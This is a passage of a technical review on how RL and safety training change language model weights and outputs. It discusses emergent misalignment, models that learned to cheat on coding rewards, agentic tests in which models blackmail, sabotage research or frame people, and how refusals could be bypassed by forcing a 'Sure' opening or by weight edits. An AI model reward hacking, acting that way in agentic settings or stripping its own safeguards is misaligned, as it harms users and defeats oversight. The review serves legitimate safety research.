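Comparing checkpoints shows which weights RL changed, but not which changes were necessary. To find out, researchers have trained only chosen parts of a model, deleted most of a finished update, and combined the updates of separately trained models. Most of this work uses mathematics or programming tasks and none of it measures refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training.

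### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained all of a model's weights and recorded which ones changed. They then went back to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every benchmark. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 percent, compared with 40.3 for full training, and the restricted PRIME model solved 72.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8. At the usual tolerance of 0.00001, the restricted and fully trained models had the same values for 94.0 percent of their weights in the DPO pair and 90.5 percent in the PRIME pair. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training the subnetwork alone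 almost recreates the fully trained model.

The match is looser than those percentages suggest, because the frozen weights match automatically. In the PRIME run that the team tracked over time, about 80 percent of the weights ended up unchanged. If the same was true here, only about half of the trained weights reached the same values in both runs. All the weights match at a tolerance of 0.0001, but RL changes are so small that many trained weights would also match their starting values at that tolerance.

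The experiment shows that the recorded weights are enough to learn the task. The team didn't train a random set of the same size for comparison, so a random set might work just as well.

### Choosing the weights in advance

Zhu and colleagues chose which weights to train using only the pretrained model. They used the low-rank approximation described earlier to label half the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model as principal. They ran RL several times, freezing different parts of the model each time, and tracked how far its answers moved from those of the starting model.

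Training only the principal weights gave the worst result, and the model's answers changed slowly. The best restricted run froze the principal weights that were not among the smallest, which left about 70 percent of the model trainable. It followed the unrestricted run closely and reached similar accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues take this as support for their geometry theory, but rounding could again explain part of it, because principal weights tend to be large. Repeating the principal-only run at a higher learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

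Training a very small random subset of the weights can also work. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, picked 1 percent of the weights in every matrix at random, froze the rest, and ran RL on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics, and sorting lists of names. They tried 20 random sets, and nearly all matched or beat full training.

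Any two of these sets barely overlapped. In the larger model, each set contained about 15 million weights, and a typical pair shared about 150,000. If learning the task required one particular group of weights, training only a random 1 percent of the model's weights would leave about 99 percent of that group frozen, and training should nearly always fail.

The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network when trained alone. Finding such a "winning ticket" usually takes repeated rounds of pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that in RL on a pretrained model, almost any subnetwork works if it is big enough. They tested five random sets of weights at each size. Results stayed close to full training down to about 0.05 percent of the weights, dropped sharply at 0.01 percent, and collapsed below that.

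The small sets needed much larger steps. For the 1 percent sets, Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times the rate for full training. The earlier example of a network that adds up a refusal score shows why larger steps on fewer weights can work. Training raised the score by 10 by adding 0.1 to each of 100 weights. Adding 1 to each of any ten of the 1,000 weights would raise it by the same amount.

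Adewuyi and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation. They found that about 44 directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the gradients of one 0.5-billion-weight model. If only a few dozen directions affect the model's answers, and each is spread over many weights, thousands of randomly chosen weights can together produce nearly any change that matters. Their proof assumes this spread, which they did not measure.

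Location still matters to some extent. Training only the first layer or only the last layer did worse than training a random set of weights of the same size. Runs with random sets also collapsed more often than ordinary RL runs. The models were small and the tasks fairly simple, and harder tasks may need more trainable weights.

This flexibility is not unique to RL. According to Adewuyi and colleagues, Xu and Zhang found in 2024 that SFT on language-understanding tasks could match full training while training only a random 0.001 percent of the weights. The redundancy behind it may therefore come mostly from pretraining.

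This is strong evidence that what a model learns through RL does not depend on updating one particular subnetwork. Unrestricted runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights, but the model can learn without changing them. However, all the restricted runs started from the same pretrained weights, and some of those may be indispensable, such as any that the model uses to recognize a harmful request. Finding them requires interventions on the finished model.

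### How much RL has to store

LoRA restricts the rank of the update instead of the number of weights that change. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full training across a range of ranks and learning rates. In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-weight Llama model reached the same peak accuracy as full training. LoRA also matched full training in a larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems, including on competition problems not used in training.

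Thinking Machines had expected this because the rewards contain so little information. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the scores carried at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million trainable numbers, and each can hold several bits. In SFT, every token of an example answer is a training signal, so a thousand-token answer can carry roughly a thousand times as much information as a single score.

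One bit is an upper limit. If a model already answers nine problems in ten correctly, each score carries only about 0.47 bits on average:

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

Thinking Machines did the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which generated about 5.3 million answers during training. Each answer was scored right or wrong, so the model received at most about 5.3 million bits from the scores. RL changed about 14 percent of its 671 billion weights, or about 94 billion, which is nearly 18,000 changed weights for every bit of reward. If the argument is right, most of those changes must be redundant or random.

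The argument gives no reason to expect the change to be in one place. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution whenever the adapter is large enough to hold one. For example, Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with similar numbers of trainable weights.

The adapter's starting directions can also matter. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the principal directions of each weight matrix. PiSSA gave no clear improvement in RL, and at high learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA.

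Rank-1 LoRA and the random sets restrict the update in nearly opposite ways. Rank-1 LoRA can change almost every entry of a matrix, but only through a rank-one update, whereas the random sets allow a high-rank update but keep 99 percent of the entries fixed. Both can match full RL on mathematics, so the sparsity and rank of the update are not determined by what the model learns.

### Thirteen trained numbers

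Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds this update to a weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top} \qquad\text{with}\qquad R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \cdots + v_u P_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of $W$ (two in the main experiments). Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which different weight matrices can share.

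RL with 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. RL with 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent. SFT with the same adapters reached only 83 and 84 percent, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to store irrelevant details of the example answers along with the useful ones, whereas the reward in RL separates the two. But the model trained on outside answers in SFT and on its own in RL, so the comparison again changes two things at once. Morris and colleagues note that SFT might behave differently on answers the model wrote.

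Much of the 15-point gain may have come from the model learning to answer in the expected format. In a second set of experiments, with different training data and prompts, the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before any training. Training thirteen numbers raised this to 91.8 percent, about the same as full training.

Harder problems left more room for improvement. Full training raised the average across six benchmarks in the second set from 40.3 to 55.2 percent. An adapter with 13 parameters raised it to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the full gain, and one with 196 parameters achieved 87 percent of the gain.

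Morris and colleagues think the model may already be able to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. The Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. It is still unknown whether such small adapters would work outside mathematics.

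TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, but before rounding, they can change billions of weights in nearly 200 matrices across all the layers of the Qwen model. Similarly, update $E$ in the earlier example added 0.1 to all 16 entries of a matrix, so a method that trained only that single number would still change every entry.

Such a change is easy to undo if the adapter is in a separate file, because deleting its 26 bytes restores the original model. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights and publishes only the result, the adapter's 13 numbers no longer appear in the file. An attacker without the original model would then have to work out what to subtract from billions of weights.

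RL need not train a small adapter directly. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained one to imitate a larger adapter that RL had produced.

### Trimming a finished update

Another approach is to train the whole model and then delete most of the update. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, call their version Subspace-Aligned Rewiring. For each large matrix, they subtract the old weights from the new ones and keep only the strongest $k$ directions of the difference, $\Delta W_k$. They then express this in terms of the directions of the original matrix $W_0$, given by $U$ and $V$, and discard the part that doesn't fit:

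$$M = U^{\top}\,\Delta W_k\,V \qquad\qquad W' = W_0 + U M V^{\top}$$

A diagonal entry of $M$ strengthens or weakens a connection the matrix already makes between an input direction and an output direction. An off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to a different output direction, so Zhang and colleagues call it rewiring.

The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts. The last column shows how much of the improvement from RL remained.

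| Model | Directions kept (%) | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | After trimming (%) | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1 | 31.7 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 99 |
| Polaris, 4B | 10 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 88 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, 32B | 1 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 87 |
| OLMo 3, 7B, RL without SFT | 30 | 22.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 96 |

On the 2025 edition of the test, trimming kept 75 to 98 percent of the gain. The paper's headline figure of over 99 percent of performance preserved is based on the whole score, including what the model could do before RL. Zhang and colleagues also tried several ranks and reported the smallest one that worked, which may make the method look slightly better than it would on new problems.

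For DeepScaleR, they report that $M$ contains 9 million numbers, or 0.58 percent of the model's size. $M$ is a compressed description of the update, and the update rebuilt from it can change practically every weight in the affected matrices. They store the smaller trimmed models in float16 because bfloat16's coarser rounding disturbs the result.

The paper is unclear about how strict the projection is. The published algorithm keeps only the strongest 1 percent of the original matrix's directions, which should leave tens of thousands of numbers in $M$, not 9 million. Elsewhere the paper defines the projection using all the directions. That projection would leave a square matrix unchanged, so most of the trimming would come from lowering the rank of the update.

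The controls suggest that much of the gain comes from the lower rank. Keeping the strongest 1 percent of the update's directions without the projection gave about the same accuracy on single attempts as the projected version. With 256 attempts per problem, the projected version solved only one problem that the other two did not. Replacing the original matrix's directions with random ones kept a little over half of the gain.

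Trimming sometimes improved a model. The 32-billion-weight OLMo model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 67.6 to 69.1 percent, and a private coding model improved on six of seven tests. Part of the full update may therefore have been useless or slightly harmful for these tasks.

But trimming worked less well on a mathematics model trained for more than 4,000 steps, whose AIME 2024 score fell from about 52 percent to about 43 percent. The same was true when RL had to teach a base model to program. If safety training likewise adds habits that the model didn't have before, its update might be harder to compress. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction following hardly changed, but they didn't test refusals.

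Researchers had already found that SFT updates, although dense, could be thinned drastically. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues identified small task-specific subnetworks in models trained with SFT, and Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, which sets a random share $p$ of the update's entries to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, the surviving entries become ten times larger, so the average update stays the same. In the refusal-score example, this would on average turn 100 changes of 0.1 into ten changes of 1.

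Wu and colleagues used DARE at this setting when they merged pairs of 7-billion-weight models. A merge of two SFT models scored 95.5 percent on GSM8K with nine tenths of each update removed, and 94.2 percent with the updates intact. In three merges of RL models, removing the same share changed the scores on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, by at most 2 points in either direction. A dense SFT update can therefore contain as much unnecessary change as a sparse RL update, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how many of those changes are needed.

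### Merging separately trained models

Merging adds the updates of two or more models to their common starting model, usually after scaling each one down. It requires no further training. It tests how much of an update's effect remains when another update changes the same weights.

Wu and colleagues found that sparse RL updates merge badly, a result they call the sparsity curse. They had expected these updates to merge well because they should interfere less. The table shows the results of averaging pairs of models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which itself scored 86.0 percent on GSM8K and 71.5 percent on MATH.

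| Models merged | GSM8K, separate models (%) | GSM8K, merged (%) | MATH, separate models (%) | MATH, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: Aryabhata and Satori | 86.8 and 86.2 | 94.2 | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 |
| RL: MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 87.3 and 90.8 | 82.4 | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 |
| RL: MATH-RL and GPG | 87.3 and 84.2 | 83.0 | 72.5 and 77.6 | 63.3 |
| RL: Oat-Zero and GPG | 90.8 and 84.2 | 78.4 | 80.1 and 77.6 | 60.8 |

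All three merged RL models did worse than both of their parents and the starting model. Averaging halves each update, which could explain losing half the improvement but not falling below the starting model. The contrast with SFT was weaker in smaller models. When Wu and colleagues averaged two SFT models with 1.5 billion weights each, the result beat the parents' average on GSM8K but fell below it on MATH.

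To explain the failures, they compared the directions of the updates in two pairs of RL models. Within each pair, the updates were nearly orthogonal in every layer, so one model's update was almost no help in predicting the other's.

This seems to conflict with the finding that separate RL runs change many of the same weights. But two updates can change exactly the same weights and still be orthogonal:

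$$(1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1)\cdot(1,\,-1,\,1,\,-1) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$$

MATH-RL and Oat-Zero come close to this pattern. RL changed 14.3 percent of the weights in the first model and 23.3 percent in the second. If the locations of the changes were unrelated, about 3.3 percent of the weights would have changed in both models. The actual figure is 11.5 percent, about three and a half times as many. About half of the weights that changed in both (5.6 percent of all weights) moved in opposite directions, so the directions matched no more often than expected by chance.

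Weights moving in opposite directions can't explain every failed merge. Wu and colleagues also merged DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, with DeepCoder, a programming model. Both runs had changed 18.5 percent of the weights, and only about a tenth of these had moved in opposite directions. But the averaged model scored 15.2 percent on a programming test, compared with 32.9 percent for DeepScaleR and 36.6 percent for DeepCoder.

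Wu and colleagues suggest that RL creates fragile pathways that break when models are averaged. When two models' changes oppose each other, their method protects these pathways by keeping the change that matters more to its own model's answers. This raised the merged MATH-RL and Oat-Zero model's score on MATH from 63.0 to 70.8 percent, still just below the starting model's score.

The scoring method may have exaggerated some of these differences. DeepCoder got 57.3 percent on MATH but only 4.8 percent on the easier GSM8K, so the scoring program probably marked many correct answers wrong. If merging changes how a model formats its answers, it could change the model's score without changing its ability to solve the problems.

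Zhang and colleagues had much better results when they merged DeepScaleR with another programming model, Archer-Code. They used TIES, an established method that drops small changes and uses a vote to resolve conflicts in the direction of the rest. The merged model scored 42.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 40.3 and 39.5 percent for its two parents, and kept nearly all of Archer-Code's programming score. Adding only the trimmed mathematics update did slightly better on both. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Ren, Lu and colleagues that found RL models easier to merge than SFT models. RL updates therefore do not always merge poorly.

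Orthogonality is also weaker evidence of separate solutions than it seems. Suppose two updates contain an identical core that accounts for 1 percent of each one's squared length, and the rest is unrelated. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.01, so they would look orthogonal even if the core produced all of the gain. This is possible because the trimming results show that a small part of an update can produce most of the gain. Comparing the trimmed updates of separate runs would show whether they share such a core.

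## Output behavior: how a small change can have broad effects

A small weight update can change almost everything a model writes. The model uses the same weights for every token, so changing a few of them can affect its answers on any topic. Each token it writes also becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different token can change the rest of an answer. So a large change in behavior is poor evidence of a large change in the weights.

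### How one token redirects an answer

Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 70 percent of the time and with "Sorry" 30 percent of the time. After "Sure" it complies in 95 percent of cases, and after "Sorry" it refuses in 98 percent. Its overall refusal rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.05 \approx 0.33$$

Training then raises the probability of "Sorry" to 95 percent and changes nothing else. The refusal rate becomes

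$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.93$$

If the answers are 200 tokens long, training has changed the probabilities at only one of the 200 positions, yet most answers now differ from beginning to end. The KL divergence between the new and old models over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the new model's answers. Only the first position contributes here, and the total is about 0.96 nats.

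This kind of safety is easy to bypass. An attacker who can force the answer to begin with "Sure" gets a compliant reply 95 percent of the time, the same rate as before training. The example does not show how training changed the weights, because the new preference for "Sorry" could come from one changed weight or from tiny changes to all of them.

### RL changes few token choices

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked for this pattern in models trained with RL on mathematics. They took answers written by an RL model and compared, at every position, its next-token probabilities with those of the base model it started from. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

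$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The study covered two RL versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end.

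These percentages need a baseline, because even two quite different models will usually agree on how to finish a word or copy a number from the line above. Meng and colleagues also trained the same base model with SFT, on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and found substantial changes at many more positions. So the sparsity isn't common to all fine-tuning, though this comparison again changes both the training method and the source of the answers.

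Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions matter by generating text with one model and swapping in the other model's token wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. Once the number of swaps reached a cap, the first model generated the rest without swaps. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to match the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| RL model | Swap | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
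|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base answers | 38 | 3.9 | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL answers | 29 | 5.0 | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base answers | 280 | 7.8 | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL answers | 173 | 10.1 | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

The base model can therefore generate most of the tokens and still match the RL model if the RL model chooses a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. Inserting base-model tokens into the RL model's output provides weaker evidence, since many kinds of disturbance can derail a long calculation. Meng and colleagues do note, however, that the inserted tokens mostly looked reasonable in context.

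The experiment doesn't reduce RL to a fixed list of 38 tokens, because the RL model had to run at every position to find where the two models disagreed and which token to use there. Those positions also differed from one answer to the next.

### Choosing among the base model's options

Meng and colleagues found that, at the changed positions, the RL model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01. They caution that moving these unlikely tokens to the top may still matter for reasoning.

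*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that RL selects among things the model can already do and doesn't teach it new ones. The study compared four pairs of base and RL models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. The two models' top-ranked tokens differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. Where they differed, the RL model's top token ranked second on average in the base model's list. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12 percent of positions.

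These disagreements occurred mostly where the base model's next token was uncertain. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, was 8 to 13 times higher there than elsewhere.

In the main test, the base model wrote the answers, but the RL model's token replaced the base model's wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the RL model's exactly. This was almost guaranteed, because both models always picked their top token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the RL model's answer. A second, more informative test used the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy was high, which affected 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens. Accuracy matched the RL model's in one pair, came close in another, and clearly improved on the base model's in the other two.

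Every token in an answer can be a likely choice even when the whole answer is extremely unlikely. Suppose an RL model's answer differs from the base model's preferred token at 38 positions, and the base model gives each of the RL model's tokens there a probability of 0.3. The chance that the base model makes all 38 choices is $0.3^{38}$, or about $10^{-20}$, though it may still solve the problem in another way. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook RL models when both had many attempts at each problem. This result is better evidence for the selection view than token ranks are.

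Akgül and colleagues also built a cheaper substitute for RL. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 50 problems that it sometimes gets right. Training then raises the probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers the probability of tokens in wrong ones, but only at high-entropy positions. At other positions, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 47.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after this training, up from 35.1 percent before. Two published RL models averaged 41.0 and 48.5 percent. These tests don't show whether the method preserves abilities outside mathematics as well as RL does.

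### The distilled adapter

A small adapter can also reproduce the change in outputs. Akgül and colleagues had each RL model answer 100 randomly chosen problems and recorded its probabilities for the most likely tokens at every position. They then trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the base model to reproduce those probabilities. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many trainable parameters as the models had weights, and the adapted models matched the RL models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

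For the smallest model, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 23.3 percent to 49.5 percent with the adapter, compared with 49.2 percent for the RL model. A much smaller adapter, with 688,000 trainable parameters, reached 48.2 percent.

A hundred problems is more data than it sounds, because the adapter learned from a full set of probabilities at each token. Equal accuracy on the two benchmarks doesn't prove Akgül and colleagues' claim that the adapter captured RL's entire effect, because it might behave differently on anything else.

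The adapter learned only from the RL model's outputs, without information about which weights RL had changed, and it acts only on the attention matrices. Like the random sets of weights and the 13 trained numbers, it shows that very different updates can produce about the same mathematical skill.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Small updates can also change something closer to a model's values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same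 code as material for a security course.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter for a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has 10,240 trainable numbers, which is fewer than one for every million weights in a model of that size.

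Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that so little is needed because models learn many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from their original training text. Making such a character more active is an easy way to produce bad advice on one topic, but the character also behaves badly on other topics. To look for such a character, they decomposed GPT-4o's internal signals into about 2.1 million features and checked which ones became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

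Most of this research uses SFT, but Wang and colleagues also ran RL on the reasoning model o3-mini. The scorer rewarded wrong answers in one of four areas, such as health advice or code. Many of these runs produced broad misalignment, even though the scores covered only that one area. The misalignment was stronger when training started from a version of o3-mini without safety training. They found no such difference with SFT on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in RL, which fits the view that RL amplifies answers the model already gives.

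Nadaf used one Qwen model with 14 billion weights to test whether this character has a definite location. Before any harmful training, he recorded how the model's internal signals changed when a prompt described the speaker as reckless instead of cautious. A few directions accounted for much of the difference in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the signals throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions he had found to the signals of a model not trained on bad advice produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

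The same approach failed on the weights. When Nadaf stopped certain matrices from changing along these directions, misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. Subtracting the matching part of a finished update, which made up only 0.3 percent of the update by size, didn't selectively remove the misbehavior either. So a behavior can depend on a few directions in a model's internal signals without having an equally simple location in its weights.

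These results come from one model, and the weight edits used only one method of turning the directions into weight changes, so a better edit might work. The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked more than the general misbehavior.

There are other reasons for caution. Wang and colleagues found that SFT on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly fast recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Rao and colleagues also found that sudden changes in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't reliably track behavior.

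Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusals. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but they responded to a standard set of harmful requests much as they had before the update. The rank-1 results therefore show that a tiny update can have broad effects, but not that it removes refusals.

### Safety that works only in some contexts

Training can also change behavior less broadly than developers intend. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned during RL to cheat on programming tasks, for example by exploiting flaws in the scoring. These models also misbehaved in other ways, so the team gave them RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment then fell to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained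 on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar split with SFT. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When they also asked it to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, which resembled the harmful part of the training data, the rate rose to 22.3 percent.

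Training on good conversations afterward worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 0.41 percent with the Python format. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full RL, but they did run SFT on answers the model itself had written to prompts requesting false trivia answers. When the training prompt was repeated, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Using the model's own answers didn't help every model they tried.

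Context-dependent behavior doesn't show where that behavior is stored in the weights. A model could store "behave well in chats" in a few neurons or across every layer and give the same answers. Context dependence does complicate tests of removability, though. If refusals are missing in agentic tasks from the start, an attacker has nothing to remove there, and a test that uses only chat prompts would miss this.

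The gap between chat and agentic behavior can be avoided. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in agentic tests largely because most of their safety training consisted of chats without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on three such tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. SFT on thousands of similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

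A much smaller set of chats, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1 percent. Adding descriptions of unused tools to chat-style RL tasks also reduced agentic misbehavior substantially. How far safety training carries over therefore depends on what the examples teach and how varied they are, as well as on how closely they resemble the test.

### From mathematics to safety

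The token-level studies and the distilled adapter involve mathematics and other reasoning problems, not refusals, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern in safety training. A refusal often depends on how an answer begins, as in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, and Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. The selection view should also apply if, before safety training, models already have much of what they need to refuse.

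This explanation would fail where the starting model almost never behaves as developers want, perhaps in unfamiliar agentic dilemmas, because RL would have few good answers to amplify. Developers would then have to supply examples, as Kutasov and colleagues did, and the resulting change might affect many more tokens and need a larger adapter.

Safety also requires more consistency than a mathematics benchmark. An adapter can match an RL model's average score while failing some problems the RL model solved, if it solves as many that the RL model failed. An adapter that matched the average refusal score in this way could still comply with some harmful requests the RL model refused, and an attacker could exploit those repeatedly. Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the right response to a request can also depend on who is asking, which tools the model has and what happened earlier in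 the task.

The swapping experiment would be easy to repeat on a model saved before and after RL safety training. Researchers could count how many token choices they must swap to restore or remove refusals, separately for chat prompts and agentic tasks, and check whether harmless requests still get useful answers. Even a very small count would only show that the refusals are fragile against someone who controls the model's output. An attacker editing the weights would still have to find which ones produce those choices.

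## Interventions on weights: where safety behavior sits

To find the weights that a model's refusals depend on, researchers have to alter the model. They disable parts of it, copy parts of a safety-trained model into a version without that training, or limit safety training to parts chosen in advance.

### What each kind of test can prove

Suppose refusals involve two parts of a network, A and B. The model might need both to refuse, or either one might be enough.

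| How refusal works | Disable A in the safety-trained model | Transplant A alone into the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | Refusals stop | No refusals appear |
| Either one is enough | Refusals continue | Refusals appear |

Disabling part of a model shows whether its safety behavior depends on that part. This test needs a control that disables random parts of the same size, because enough damage anywhere will stop almost any behavior. Transplanting the part into a model without safety training shows whether it is enough to produce the safety behavior there.

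Any weight that safety training left unchanged is the same in the models before and after training, so transplanting weights from one to the other moves only the changes. Transplants therefore directly test which changes matter, though so far researchers have only moved large parts of a model at a time.

Training only a chosen set of weights can show that changes there are enough to produce the behavior, but not that ordinary training would put it there. These experiments also need a randomly chosen set for comparison, because RL on mathematics worked when training was limited to almost any random 1 percent of the weights.

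### How few weights refusals need

The usual starting point is a 2024 study in which Wei and colleagues disabled weights and removed directions from weight matrices in Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained with both SFT and RLHF. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the regions critical for safety made up about 3 percent of the weights and 2.5 percent of the directions. Safety was easier to separate from general ability in the MLP matrices, which process each token position separately, than in the attention matrices, which move information between positions.

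Three percent of a model with 7 billion weights is still 210 million weights. Later work has looked for smaller sets, with mixed results.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) found that disabling selected weights had only a small effect on refusals. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe in words what a weight update had taught a model, then used that copy to select rows of weights linked to a described behavior. (A row holds the weights that produce one output value of a matrix.) Disabling 0.5 percent of the eligible rows changed the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 57.9 percent to 64.1 percent when the aim was to maintain refusals, and to 55.4 percent when the aim was to weaken them.

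Most other methods of choosing rows, including two from Wei and colleagues, either changed the refusal rate in the same direction whether the goal was to raise or lower it, or barely changed it. A drop of 2.5 points is far from removing a behavior, and some of it could be noise. The paper describes Qwen3-14B only as post-trained, so the result can't be attributed specifically to SFT, preference optimization or RL.

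Harmful answers may depend on far fewer weights than refusals do. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks. Disabling 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks. Disabling random weights of similar size didn't have this effect, and neither did disabling the weights ranked just below the chosen ones.

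The chosen weights were necessary but far from sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights can't produce language. The edit also made the models follow instructions less well and refuse more harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance.

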